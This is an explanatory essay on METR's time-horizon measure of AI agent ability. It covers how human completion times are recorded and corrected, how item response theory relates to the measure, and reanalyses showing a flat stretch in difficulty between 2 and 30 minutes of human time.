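# Separating difficulty from duration when measuring what AI agents can do

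## How the length of a task became a measure of AI ability

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task on its own using tools, for example by writing and running code. Researchers usually test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and report the share of tasks that an agent completes. Most benchmarks cover a narrow range of difficulty and quickly stop being useful, because early systems fail almost every task and later ones pass almost every task. Scores from different benchmarks, such as 90% on one from 2019 and 30% on one from 2025, also cannot be compared on a single scale.

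In March 2025, METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems, proposed a common scale for measuring AI ability by task length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) ranked tasks by how long skilled people need to complete them. It defined an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. The horizon was 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the strongest systems, and the horizon of the best agents had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, METR reported that the abilities that matter for AI research and development were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty et al., *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

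The graph of this trend has been widely read. *Against the METR graph* (Witkin, 2026) quotes the forecasters of the AI Futures Project, who rated METR's tasks "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". But a task can be long and easy, or short and hard, so a time horizon indicates ability only to the extent that the longer tasks METR chose are also harder.

### How METR computes a time horizon

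Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between one and thirty seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 come from a suite called HCAST and take from about a minute to about 30 hours. They include looking up a fact on Wikipedia (1 minute), repairing the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes), and writing a script that converts data between formats after inferring the rules from examples (56 minutes). The remaining seven are machine learning research problems, each nominally eight hours long.

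METR then timed skilled professionals, whom it calls baseliners, on most of these tasks. They had about five years of relevant experience on average and got the same instructions and tools as the agents. The human time of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. If one baseliner needs one hour and another needs four, the human time is two hours rather than two and a half. Where METR had no usable successful attempt, its researchers estimated a time. In the reanalysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people shifts the level of the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

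Each agent attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored every run. Where the program returned a graded score, METR set a threshold at human performance and counted anything below it as a failure. The last step was to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for probabilities, to each agent's successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (log h − log t)))

Here p is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t. The fitted number h is the agent's 50% time horizon, because when t equals h the bracket is zero and p is one half. The fitted number β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

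The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. With natural logarithms, the odds are (h/t) raised to the power β. An agent with h = 4 hours and β = 1 has odds of 4 to 1 on a one-hour task, a success rate of 80%, so its 80% horizon is 1 hour. On a 16-hour task its odds are 1 to 4, a success rate of 20%. A success rate of 99% requires odds of 99 to 1, which this agent reaches only on tasks shorter than two and a half minutes. A slope of 1 is realistic, because Kwa and colleagues put the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

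The logistic curve is a choice of convenience. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to mathematical programming problems, uses the curve to summarize the data, not to explain how an agent's reasoning breaks down. A different curve, in which success decays exponentially with the time humans take, ranked the systems there in nearly the same order. Thomas Kwa of METR cautions in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) that two numbers determine the whole curve, so the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement, and its estimate can even fall when an agent improves on hard tasks.

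### Item response theory

Psychometricians, who study the measurement of mental traits, faced a version of the same problem in educational testing. They wanted to compare pupils who had taken different tests, but a raw score depends on the questions as much as on the pupil. To solve this, they developed a family of statistical models called item response theory (IRT). An IRT model uses a table of who succeeded at which tasks to estimate every respondent's ability and every task's difficulty together.

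The simplest version is the Rasch model:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

The respondent's ability is θ and the task's difficulty is b. The chance of success depends only on the difference between them. A task's difficulty is defined as the ability at which a respondent has an even chance of success. A respondent whose ability is one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time.

Tasks also differ in how sharply they separate strong respondents from weak ones. The two-parameter model gives each task its own discrimination, a:

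P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

A respondent one unit above the difficulty succeeds 88% of the time when a = 2, but only 62% of the time when a = 0.5. A three-parameter model adds a minimum chance of success for questions that a respondent can get right by guessing. None of these models uses the time taken to complete a task. A task has a high difficulty because only respondents who do well on other tasks complete it.

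The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves the gaps between them unchanged, and so the predicted chances too. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination also leaves the predictions unchanged. (The Rasch formula makes this choice of unit less obvious by setting the discrimination to 1.) Analysts have to fix the zero and the unit by convention, for instance by giving the average task a difficulty of zero. An increase from 1.2 to 2.4 therefore doesn't mean that ability has doubled.

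A scale whose points have no meaning outside it is awkward for telling the public how fast AI is improving. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives the example of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses IRT to merge many benchmarks into one series. The alternative, which Nguyen and Fithian call capability anchoring, is to tie the scale to an outside quantity that people already understand. The analyst estimates abilities and difficulties, fits the relation between difficulty and the outside quantity, and reports each agent's ability as the value of that quantity at which the agent has an even chance of success. Educational researchers had earlier done something similar for reading ability with the Lexile Framework. Human time is an attractive anchor because people can understand what a two-hour task is without knowing any statistics.

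METR's formula has the same form as the two-parameter model, with log h replacing ability and log t replacing difficulty. As a shortcut, METR fixes each task's difficulty in advance from human time, instead of estimating it from the agents' results, and estimates only the agents' parameters. Kwa and colleagues describe their method as IRT with human time ratings in place of learned difficulties. They also set the chance of a lucky guess to zero, which affects only the oldest systems on the multiple-choice tasks.

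METR's formula also assigns a slope to each agent, whereas the two-parameter model assigns one to each task. The curves of two agents can therefore cross in METR's formula. For example, an agent with a 50% horizon of 3 hours and a slope of 2 has an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours. That is longer than the 80% horizon of the agent in the example above, even though that agent's 50% horizon is 4 hours. Nguyen and Fithian prefer a single slope for all agents. This turns the formula into a Rasch model with log human time as the difficulty, and it predicted unseen results better than METR's version on 11 of 12 measures.

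By using human time in place of difficulty, METR assumes that all tasks with the same human time are equally difficult for an agent, and that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. METR's own results contradict the first assumption. Its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports how a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes does on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. The agent succeeds every time on about a third of them, fails every time on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. If difficulty depended only on length, the agent would have a roughly even chance on each of these tasks, and it would succeed in all six of the runs METR now makes on only about one task in 64.

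### Four quantities that length can stand for

Discussions of time horizons often run together four things, and it helps to keep them apart.

| Quantity | How researchers obtain it | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Human time | By timing skilled people who complete the task, or by estimating their time | Minutes or hours |
| Human difficulty | From the pattern of people's successes and failures | None; the scale is conventional |
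| Agent difficulty | From the pattern of agents' successes and failures | None; the scale is conventional |
| An agent's own time or computation | From logs of the agent's runs | Minutes, units of text processed, or money |

Upgrading an old database through forty successive versions would be a long but easy task. Suppose each upgrade works only on the result of the previous one, the manual lists every command, and each step takes fifteen minutes of typing and checking. The work would take a person ten hours, and almost any patient office worker would succeed.

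On the podcast AXRP, in the episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, host Daniel Filan gave an example of a short but hard task to Rein, a METR researcher and co-author of the 2025 paper. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes a couple of minutes. Solving a simple differential equation takes about as long for people who can do it, but far fewer people can. Because METR averages only successful attempts, it would record about the same human time for both tasks, and the difference in human difficulty would not show.

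A task's difficulty for an agent need not match its difficulty or duration for people. An agent trained on mathematics textbooks may solve the differential equation easily. Kwa and colleagues found the reverse when they tested agents on five real issues from their own code. "Issue 11" required simple comments in ten Python files, and a maintainer finished it in five minutes. Three agents from 2024 failed in all of roughly 30 runs. But a contractor who did not know the code took 93 minutes, and by that measure the agents' failure is not very surprising. The example shows a mismatch with the maintainer's time, but it doesn't show how the issue would rank for people with no more background than the agents.

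A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about four hours, not to how long the agent works. METR reports that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they look up less and often write working code at the first attempt. In the 2025 data, more than 80% of successful runs also cost less than a tenth of what a software engineer would have earned for the same work. The horizon calculation takes only one result from each run, whether it passed, and ignores speed and cost.

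METR restricts what counts as a long task. Under its definition, a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. This rules out the crudest way of making a task long without making it hard, but the database upgrade still counts as long, because its steps have to be done one after another.

### Why METR chose length, and the objection

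METR chose task length for practical reasons. It wanted to plot systems released years apart on a single vertical axis, and people can time both a two-second choice and an eight-hour project. The unit is also familiar. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, considers expert time the most useful way to make benchmark results intuitive.

Rein also told Filan that expertise was left out intentionally. Benchmark designers had long looked for questions that fewer and fewer people can answer, and AI systems kept answering them, up to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yet the same systems struggled with errands not much harder than booking a flight. A measure of how rare a skill is among people misses this weakness. The time a task takes people who already have the expertise may better reflect the number of actions it requires, and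 so the capacity for sustained independent work. Rein called this idea speculative and said the number of actions is hard to define.

Filan also raised other measures of difficulty, such as people's ratings on a scale of 1 to 10, the years of education a task requires, and the share of people who succeed. Rein's main worry about success rates was that failures are hard to interpret. METR may have picked the wrong specialist, or the baseliner may have grown bored or given up early to move on to a task more likely to earn a bonus. A success shows that someone can do the task in that time. This is a sound reason to distrust the failures METR collected, but a weaker reason to think that failures carry no information about difficulty. Rein agreed that METR could use them if it had more attempts per task. METR has not tried all the alternative measures.

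Evidence also supported using length as a measure. In the 2025 data, the logarithm of the time humans took accounted for about 83% of the variation in success rates between tasks. That is a strong relation, but the tasks ran from seconds to many hours. Over such a range, almost any sensible measure of size would separate the tasks that agents can do from those they cannot. The 83% figure is compatible with the wide differences among two-hour tasks in the GPT-5 results.

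The best-known objection is to the idea itself. *The "Length" of "Horizons"*, a 2025 essay, argues that difficulty is not in general a function of time, because tasks are hard in different ways. Claude Shannon needed about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen needed about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but on this view it makes no sense to call Amundsen's feat three fifths as hard. Digging a canal across Mexico single-handedly would be hard because it takes so much energy, factoring a trillion digits of π because it takes so much computation, and persuading a head of state to end a war because of the people involved. The essay accepts that difficulty often rises with time when all else is equal, but argues that other things usually aren't equal.

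In the comments, one reader compared the horizon trend to scaling laws, the regular fall in AI systems' prediction errors as developers enlarge the systems and their training data. Nobody had derived from first principles that lower error would bring useful abilities, but scaling laws proved informative anyway. Another reader saw no reason why a measure of AI systems should also rank humans, whose limits, such as a small working memory, are different. The essay itself allows a similar defence, that task length might correlate with much else, as Raven's Matrices, a test made of abstract visual patterns, turned out to do.

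The objection is weak against using a horizon to summarize how agents perform on METR's software tasks, where length and success are related. It is much stronger against inferring that an agent with a five-year horizon could do what Shannon did, because METR's tasks all have known success criteria that a program can check, and the discovery of information theory had none.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that a claim that progress is speeding up needs a scale on which each step is the same size, as one degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming. Benchmark scores may put AI systems in the right order without showing how much better one is than another. Reporting ability in minutes does not solve this problem. Although hours are equal units of time, the step from a one-hour to a two-hour horizon need not be the same gain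 in ability as the step from eight hours to sixteen.

Measured horizons therefore depend on what makes METR's longer tasks long. The essay *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* distinguishes length due to repetition or many subtasks from length that comes with intrinsic difficulty. People stay reliable over long stretches of repetitive work, but much less so when the work itself gets harder. METR could make its next set of 100-hour tasks as easy or as hard as it liked, and the measured horizons would shift accordingly. A forecaster who extends the existing trend line to 100 hours assumes whatever mix of length and difficulty the present tasks contain. It is impossible to determine that mix from human times alone, or from a curve that uses human time as its only measure of difficulty.

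## How human completion times are measured and where they go wrong

Suppose METR adds a task that requires repairing a broken data pipeline so that a test program passes. Four human baseliners attempt it. Two succeed, one after 2 hours and the other after 4.5 hours. The third gives up after 5 hours, and the fourth is still stuck when the attempt ends after 8 hours. METR's procedure uses only the successful attempts, so it would put the task at 3 hours, the geometric mean of 2 and 4.5. The 13 hours spent on failed attempts would not affect the estimate.

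### From an attempt to a number

Most of the baseliners in the 2025 study had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and the software engineers among them had more experience than the machine learning and cybersecurity specialists. METR asks baseliners to finish as quickly as possible. On an HCAST task, they work towards a target score, and an attempt that reaches it counts as a success. For each machine learning research problem, Kwa and colleagues instead fixed the human time at 8 hours and set the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for 7 to 9 hours, so the human results determined the pass mark but not the task's length.

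The study used more than 800 attempts, which took people 2,529 hours in total. METR has since enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, and about four people typically attempt each one, according to Nguyen and Fithian. METR relies on expert estimates for 29% of the tasks (about 66), because nobody had attempted the task or everyone who tried had failed. METR also uses some completion times from the test runs that check new tasks for faults.

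Estimates of human completion times can be badly wrong. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's dataset put the easy version of one of the contributor's tasks at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. Such errors matter most for long tasks, because METR more often has to estimate their times. Cotra gives this as one reason why horizons for the latest agents are much noisier than those of 2025.

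A human time also depends on whom METR times. METR's baseliners are skilled but lack the background of someone who does similar work every day, so METR thinks its times probably overestimate how long an expert would take. In the small experiment on METR's own code, contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as its maintainers. Both times are valid, but for different groups of people, and a horizon of four hours means four hours for people like METR's baseliners. Thomas Kwa of METR notes that top engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, would be faster.

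The choice of average is another convention. According to Kwa, an ordinary average of the successful times would make them about 25% longer.

### What the failed attempts contain

People often fail at the longer tasks. In the 2025 study, almost half of their attempts at the HCAST tasks and the machine learning research problems failed (272 of 558), compared with only 13 of 249 attempts at the single-step tasks, which take a few seconds. Leaving failures out therefore discards a much larger share of the attempts at long tasks than at short ones.

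First, the recorded time leaves out evidence about human difficulty. METR would have recorded the same 3 hours for the pipeline task if all four baseliners had completed it in about that time, even though the task would then have been easier for people.

Omitting failures also biases the times downward, because slow people are more likely to run out of time or patience. The baseliner who was stuck after 8 hours might have finished after 12, and if METR had waited, those 12 hours would have entered the average. The people who succeed on a hard task are also likely to be more able than those who fail, so the recorded time for a hard task comes from a stronger group than the time for an easy one.

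Kwa, like Rein, defends leaving out failed attempts because baseliners often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task, but accepts that counting them would increase the measured task lengths. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for using human success rates anyway, because people also become less reliable on longer tasks. In its view, agents' progress towards human ability is better judged against the human success rate at each task length than against a fixed rate of 50%.

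METR's worry applies to successes as well, because the bonuses that may have led some people to quit probably also affected how fast the others worked. Discarding a failure amounts to assuming that the person who failed would have needed about as long as those who succeeded. That assumption is certainly false for someone who has already worked for 8 hours on a "3-hour" task.

### Counting a failure as a minimum time

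Survival analysis is the usual statistical method for such data. Medical statisticians developed it for studies that end while some patients are still alive, so researchers know only that those patients lived longer than the study lasted. In the same way, a failure after X hours shows that this person needed more than X hours.

To apply the method to the pipeline task, let m be the median time that people need. For each possible m, the analyst calculates how well it fits all four attempts:

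L(m) = f(2) × f(4.5) × S(5) × S(8)

Here f(t) is the relative likelihood of finishing at time t, and S(t) is the chance of needing longer than t. Both depend on m. A success contributes through f, because its time is known, and a failure contributes through S. The best estimate is the m that maximizes L.

The calculation assumes, as is common, that the natural logarithms of people's completion times follow a normal distribution. It uses a standard deviation of 0.78, which Barry estimated from successful attempts in a research note for METR (March 2026).

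If the median were 3 hours, 26% of people would still be working after 5 hours and 10% after 8 hours, so the chance of seeing both failures would be less than 3%. If the median were 5.9 hours, that chance would be 20%. The 2-hour success would then be surprisingly fast, but 5.9 hours still fits the four attempts best, about three and a half times as well as 3 hours does. Counting the failures therefore almost doubles the estimate of the task's human time, from 3 hours to 5.9.

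The result depends on why the attempts failed. If the third baseliner left after 5 hours for a better-paid task, and was no further from finishing than anyone else, the method is still valid, because it only requires that the decision to stop be unrelated to how much longer the person would have needed. If the baseliner left because the task was clearly going to take days, 5.9 hours is too low. If METR picked the wrong kind of specialist, it would be right to remove the attempt, and the estimate from the remaining three would be 4.9 hours, still well above 3.

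Survival analysis in this form also assumes that everyone would eventually finish the task. Some people would never solve a differential equation, because they have never learned how. The method would count their failures as evidence that the equation takes very long to solve, and so mistake difficulty for duration. Survival analysis therefore removes one bias from METR's times, but an analyst who wants to know whether a task is long or hard still has to distinguish people who needed more time from people who needed more knowledge.

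### How noisy the recorded times are

Successful attempts at the same task also vary widely in duration. Barry treats each successful time as the task's true length multiplied by a random error, and estimates the size of the errors from tasks with several successes. About 80% of single successful attempts fall within a factor of 3 of the true length. Barry also checked METR's estimates of task length, using tasks that METR had estimated before obtaining successful attempts. About 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of 4.

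Averaging completion times across successes shrinks the standard deviation of the errors by the square root of the number of successes, so two successes give 0.55 instead of 0.78. For the pipeline task, recorded at 3 hours, two successes give an 80% range of roughly 1.5 to 6 hours, and four would narrow it to between 1.8 and 5 hours. These ranges are still too optimistic, because Barry measured the spread only among successes and did not correct for the people who failed.

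Even in a suite of 228 tasks, random errors in the completion times do not cancel out at the long end of the scale. Among the tasks that METR lists as the longest, more will have times that are too long than too short. If the dataset lists a 6-hour task at 18 hours, an agent that completes it gets credit for an 18-hour task. This tends to raise the 50% horizons of the strongest agents. Random errors also weaken the relation between length and success, which flattens the fitted curve and lowers the 80% horizons.

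Barry first capped the listed task lengths at 8 hours, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent agents by 10–15%. Some horizons still exceeded 8 hours, so a few wildly exaggerated task lengths cannot fully explain the long horizons.

The second remedy, known as simulation and extrapolation, rests on the idea that anyone who can see what additional noise does to a result can guess what less noise would do. It has three steps:

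1. Add random errors to the human times, in several amounts, and create 200 artificial datasets for each amount. An amount of λ = 1 means as much noise as the real data already contain.
2. Calculate the horizon in every dataset and fit a curve to the results: horizon with added noise = observed horizon × exp(βλ).
3. Follow the curve back to λ = −1, where the added noise would exactly remove the noise in the data. The corrected horizon is the observed horizon × exp(−β).

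The correction lowered the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the longest of any agent at the time, by 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. The fitted curve thus implies that doubling the noise would have raised the horizon by about 57%. The agent's 80% horizon rose by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes. The correction did not substantially change the 50% horizons of agents released before Claude Opus 4.5, presumably because those horizons were well within the suite's range of task lengths, so both shorter and longer tasks constrained the curve.

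The exact numbers are unreliable. When Barry added as much noise as the data already had, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes did not change and sometimes rose by 150%. The method also has to extrapolate to human times without errors, which nobody can observe. Barry estimates that the correction lowers the strongest agents' horizons by about 30% overall, but anything from no reduction to 60% is possible. The correction depends on the choice of curve too, and was only 6% when all agents shared one slope. METR's published 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.3 to 66 hours, easily contains both the original and the corrected value.

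### What the errors do to horizons and to the trend

METR calculates its intervals by resampling tasks and runs, but treats each human time as exact. Some of METR's critics have had to do the same. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* warns that its own intervals are too narrow for this reason, and that not all the raw human data needed to widen them were available.

In November 2026, ErnestScribbler reanalyzed METR's data, treating the human times as uncertain. The reanalysis allows for the small number of attempts per task, the failed attempts and the tasks for which METR had to rely on an estimate, and it carries the uncertainty through to the horizons and the doubling time.

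Uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals around the horizons by only 14%, because the choice of tasks already makes them very wide. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error could shift the horizons much more, by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every variation.

Barry's correction for noise shortens the horizons of the strongest agents, while counting failures lengthens horizons. A horizon adjusted for both could be above or below the value METR published.

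The doubling time is more stable because lengthening every human time by the same factor moves the whole trend line up without changing its slope. If every human time should be 2.3 times as long, every horizon becomes 2.3 times as long too. With a doubling time of seven months, agents would then have reached any given horizon about eight months earlier than METR's graph shows. Counting failures moves the dates by two and a half to four months.

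An error in the human completion times changes the slope only if it grows or shrinks with task length. Even then, the wide range of lengths limits the effect. Kwa points out that METR's tasks span a factor of about 10,000, or a little over 13 doublings. Suppose the times are correct for the shortest tasks and drift steadily until they are wrong by a factor of two for the longest. Agents' progress across the whole range would then be one doubling more or fewer than METR counted, which would change the doubling time by only about 8%.

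ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have had stronger baseliners on its harder tasks, a bias that could not be tested with the available data. For example, a short task might take an average baseliner 1 hour and a long one 16 hours. If METR gives the long task to people who work twice as fast, it records 8 hours. Suppose the best agents need 28 months to get from the first task to the second. Their horizon has actually doubled four times, once every seven months, but METR's figures show only three doublings, one about every nine months. Progress would then be faster than the published trend.

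The bias could arise even if METR did not deliberately assign stronger people to harder tasks. If baseliners can choose their tasks, the more confident ones may choose the harder tasks. Even if METR assigned people at random, weaker baseliners would fail hard tasks more often, so the average would include fewer of their times. Survival analysis would reduce this second effect because it includes failed attempts, but it could not correct for a task that only strong people attempted.

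Such errors matter most for claims about recent changes in the trend. A twofold error makes little difference over 13 doublings, but in the example it removed one of four. Kwa reports a related concern from a colleague, Tom Cunningham. Most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so if METR's estimates for them are systematically too high or too low, it could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

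ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test whether harder tasks had stronger baseliners. The test requires knowing which attempts came from the same person. An analyst could then compare the speed of people who attempted the long tasks with that of other baseliners, using shorter tasks that both groups attempted, and adjust the human times for any difference.

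## Estimating difficulty from agents' results and comparing it with human time

Suppose two tasks each take skilled people 20 minutes. Most agents complete the first, but only the strongest few complete the second. METR's formula assigns both tasks the same difficulty, but an IRT model fitted to the agents' results assigns the second a higher difficulty. The IRT model doesn't use human times, so an analyst can check how well its difficulty estimates agree with them.

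Capability anchoring with human time takes three steps:

1. Estimate agent difficulties and abilities with an IRT model.
2. Regress agent difficulty on the logarithm of human time. The result is the conversion curve, which gives the average difficulty of tasks of each length.
3. Convert each agent's ability into a 50% time horizon, the length at which the difficulty on the curve equals that ability.

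METR's shortcut of assuming a straight line can hide two problems. If the real curve is flat somewhere, longer tasks in that range are no harder for agents than shorter ones. If many tasks lie far from the curve, human time poorly predicts the difficulty of any single task.

### A model with a flexible curve

Nguyen and Fithian estimated the conversion curve in October 2026 from METR's public data on 26 agents and 228 tasks. The tasks fall into 79 families of one to about twenty similar tasks. The simplest way to follow the three steps is to fit a Rasch model and then draw a curve through its difficulty estimates. This method predicted new results nearly as well as anything else they tried. Their Model 1 instead fits everything at once by replacing the straight line in METR's formula with a curve that all agents share.

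Model 2 also gives each task a difficulty of its own. In the notation of the Rasch model, it has two parts:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β(θ − b)

b = f(log₂ t) + u + e

The first line is the Rasch model with an explicit slope β, which is the same for all agents and tasks. The second line splits the difficulty of a task with human time t into the average difficulty of tasks of that length, f(log₂ t); a deviation u shared by all tasks in its family; and a deviation e specific to the task.

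The conversion curve f is a monotone cubic spline, a smooth piecewise polynomial curve that can level off but never fall. Nguyen and Fithian fix its two ends so that difficulty equals log₂ t for the shortest and longest tasks. Over the whole range, one unit of difficulty therefore corresponds on average to one doubling of human time, and a flat stretch requires a steeper one elsewhere.

Both deviations follow normal distributions with a mean of zero. Their standard deviations, τ for families and σ for single tasks, can vary with human time. Suppose a family of code-breaking puzzles is 1.5 units harder than expected for its length, and one puzzle in the family is another 0.5 units harder. That puzzle lies 2 units above the curve. Without the family effect, the model would treat twenty similar puzzles as twenty separate pieces of evidence that tasks of their length are hard. METR limits this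 problem with a rule of thumb, dividing each task's weight by the square root of its family's size.

The model also has to allow for repeated runs, because an agent that fails a task once usually fails it again. If runs were independent and difficulty depended only on length, about 60% of the sets of runs by one agent on one task would be unanimous, meaning all successes or all failures. In METR's data, 83% are. Giving each task its own difficulty explains part of the excess, but some agents also do unexpectedly well or badly on particular tasks. Model 2 therefore draws a separate success rate, p*, for every pair of agent and task:

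p* ~ Beta(pφ, (1 − p)φ), where φ = (1 − ρ)/ρ

The average of this distribution is the p from the first formula, and ρ is the correlation between two runs. Runs are nearly independent when ρ is close to 0 and almost always have the same result when it is close to 1. With ρ = 0.5, for example, eight runs would be about as informative as 1.8 independent ones, so eight failures on one task would provide much less evidence than failures on eight different tasks.

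An agent's predicted success rate at a given length is an average over easier and harder tasks of that length. The model takes this average over a normal distribution with mean f(log₂ t) and variance σ² + τ². Because the distribution is symmetric, the average is one half where the curve f(log₂ t) equals the agent's ability θ, so the 50% horizon depends only on the curve and θ. Horizons for other success rates also depend on how widely tasks are spread around the curve.

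### Predicting results on unseen tasks

A flexible curve always fits existing data at least as well as a straight line, so Nguyen and Fithian compared the models' predictions on tasks left out of the fitting. They split the task families into five groups, fitted each model to four, predicted the results on the fifth, and repeated this until every group had been left out once. Keeping each family in one group prevents a model from predicting a task well just because it was fitted to a near copy.

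They scored the predictions in four ways. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted chance and the result, and the log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. The other two scores test the 50% and 80% horizons directly. For an 80% horizon, each failure on a task shorter than the horizon adds a penalty of 0.8 points, and each success on a longer one adds 0.2. The total penalty rises if the estimate is too long, because more failures fall below it, or too short, because more successes fall above it. They averaged each of these two scores over nearby success rates to reduce noise. Calculating all four scores with three ways of weighting large families gave 12 measures.

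On all 12, Models 1 and 2 did better than the straight line with a shared slope. That line had already done better than METR's formula.

Barry had tried monotone splines earlier in the year without any such gain, in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the same note that estimated the errors in human times. Barry fitted a separate spline to each agent, and Nguyen and Fithian think this is why it failed, since a shared curve can draw on the results of all 26 agents. If the relation between length and difficulty is mainly a property of the tasks, estimating it separately for each agent mostly adds noise.

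The improvement is concentrated among agents from the time of GPT-4, especially six with METR horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Their 50% horizons change substantially, and some of the new estimates fall outside METR's published 95% intervals. For the strongest agents, the straight line and the two new models give nearly the same success curves, so the latest horizons change much less. Most comparisons for single agents are too uncertain to show a difference, and the evidence for the flexible curve comes from pooling them.

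### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

The conversion curve is nearly straight over most of its range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In METR's suite, tasks that take people 30 minutes are on average hardly more difficult for agents than tasks that take people 2 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's graph.

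An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that each unit of ability doubles an agent's odds of success, and that an agent has a 2-minute horizon, meaning it succeeds on 50% of 2-minute tasks. Going from 2 to 30 minutes takes 3.9 doublings. On a straight line that adds one unit of difficulty per doubling, the agent would need 3.9 more units of ability to reach a 30-minute horizon, which would raise its success rate on 2-minute tasks to 94%. If the real curve adds only 0.5 units of difficulty over that range, the agent needs only 0.5 more units of ability, and its success rate on 2-minute tasks rises to 59%.

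In a flat stretch, small errors in an agent's estimated ability also cause large errors in its horizon. An error of a quarter of a unit in ability changes the horizon by 19% on the straight line, but almost fourfold in the middle of the flat stretch. Two agents with horizons of 4 and 15 minutes may have nearly the same ability, and Nguyen and Fithian find that the two agents' success rates differ little at any task length.

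The cause of the flat stretch is unknown. Tasks in this range may be about equally hard for agents, perhaps because the extra minutes go into reading and typing, which agents do quickly. The flat stretch could also come from METR's choice of tasks. Barry points out that fewer than 240 tasks span lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, so the results depend heavily on which kinds of task are common at each length. If METR's 2-minute tasks are unusually hard for agents, or its 30-minute tasks unusually easy, the curve will be flat there even if time and difficulty rise together in software work generally.

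Errors in the human times could also contribute to the flat stretch. Suppose many of the tasks in this range really take about 8 minutes. With timing errors of the size that Barry found, most of their measured times would fall between about 3 and 24 minutes if each came from a single successful attempt. The tasks would then appear to differ in length while being equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian treat every human time as exact, so their curve cannot rule this out. More baseliners on these tasks would let METR see whether the differences in length persist.

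Nobody knows the shape of the curve beyond about 30 hours, where METR's tasks end. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why new, longer tasks should follow the present line. The curve could level off again or become steeper, and an analyst who fits only straight lines would not notice.

### Reporting ability without converting it to minutes

Steps 1 and 2 already give every agent an ability, and a researcher who distrusts the conversion can stop there. Nguyen and Fithian compared the abilities from Model 2 with METR's published horizons for the agents that were the best of their time. Since the ability scale has no natural zero or unit, they chose two constants, u and v, that brought the two series as close together as possible:

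minutes = 2^(u + v × ability)

The rescaled abilities almost match METR's horizons, with an R² of 0.996 on the logarithmic scale, and are visibly closer to them than Model 2's own horizons are. METR's graph is therefore almost exactly a graph of ability rescaled to minutes.

The agreement holds because most of the conversion curve is close to straight. An agent's estimated ability depends on its results on all tasks, from seconds to many hours, so the flat stretch has little influence on it, even in a model that assumes a straight line. The flat stretch causes error mainly when the analyst converts ability into minutes. If the whole curve had been strongly bent, METR's horizons would have matched neither the abilities nor the correct number of minutes.

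An R² this high is less surprising than it seems, because both series summarize the same agents' results on the same tasks and both rise almost steadily. The 2025 essay *How to game the METR plot* had already suggested that horizons might add little information beyond an agent's accuracy on the benchmark. The comparison doesn't test whether METR's tasks are the right ones. But it helps readers interpret the graph, because they can correctly read a jump from 4 to 15 minutes as a small gain in ability even if it is doubtful as a measure of task length.

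Nguyen and Fithian also offer a compromise between minutes and the abstract ability scale. They plot the chance of success on tasks of fixed lengths, such as 1 minute, 15 minutes, 1 hour and 4 hours, against the agents' release dates. Human time is used only to label the tasks. The curves for 4-minute and 15-minute tasks nearly coincide, so the flat stretch is easy to see, but the exponential growth that made METR's graph famous is much harder to see in this plot.

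### When minutes are a valid measure of ability

Nguyen and Fithian list five questions about any attempt to express ability through an outside quantity such as human time:

1. Do the tasks represent the real work in which the agent is supposed to be capable?
2. Is one number for each task's difficulty and one for each agent's ability enough to predict success?
3. Does the outside quantity mean the same thing for every task, is it the thing of interest, and have researchers measured it well?
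4. Does it predict difficulty, and so success? (They call this predictiveness.)
5. Does a given increase in it mean the same gain in difficulty everywhere on the scale? (They call this comparability.)

They test only predictiveness and comparability, and assume the answer to the first three questions is yes. The assumption about measurement is generous for human time, because baseliners disagree widely.

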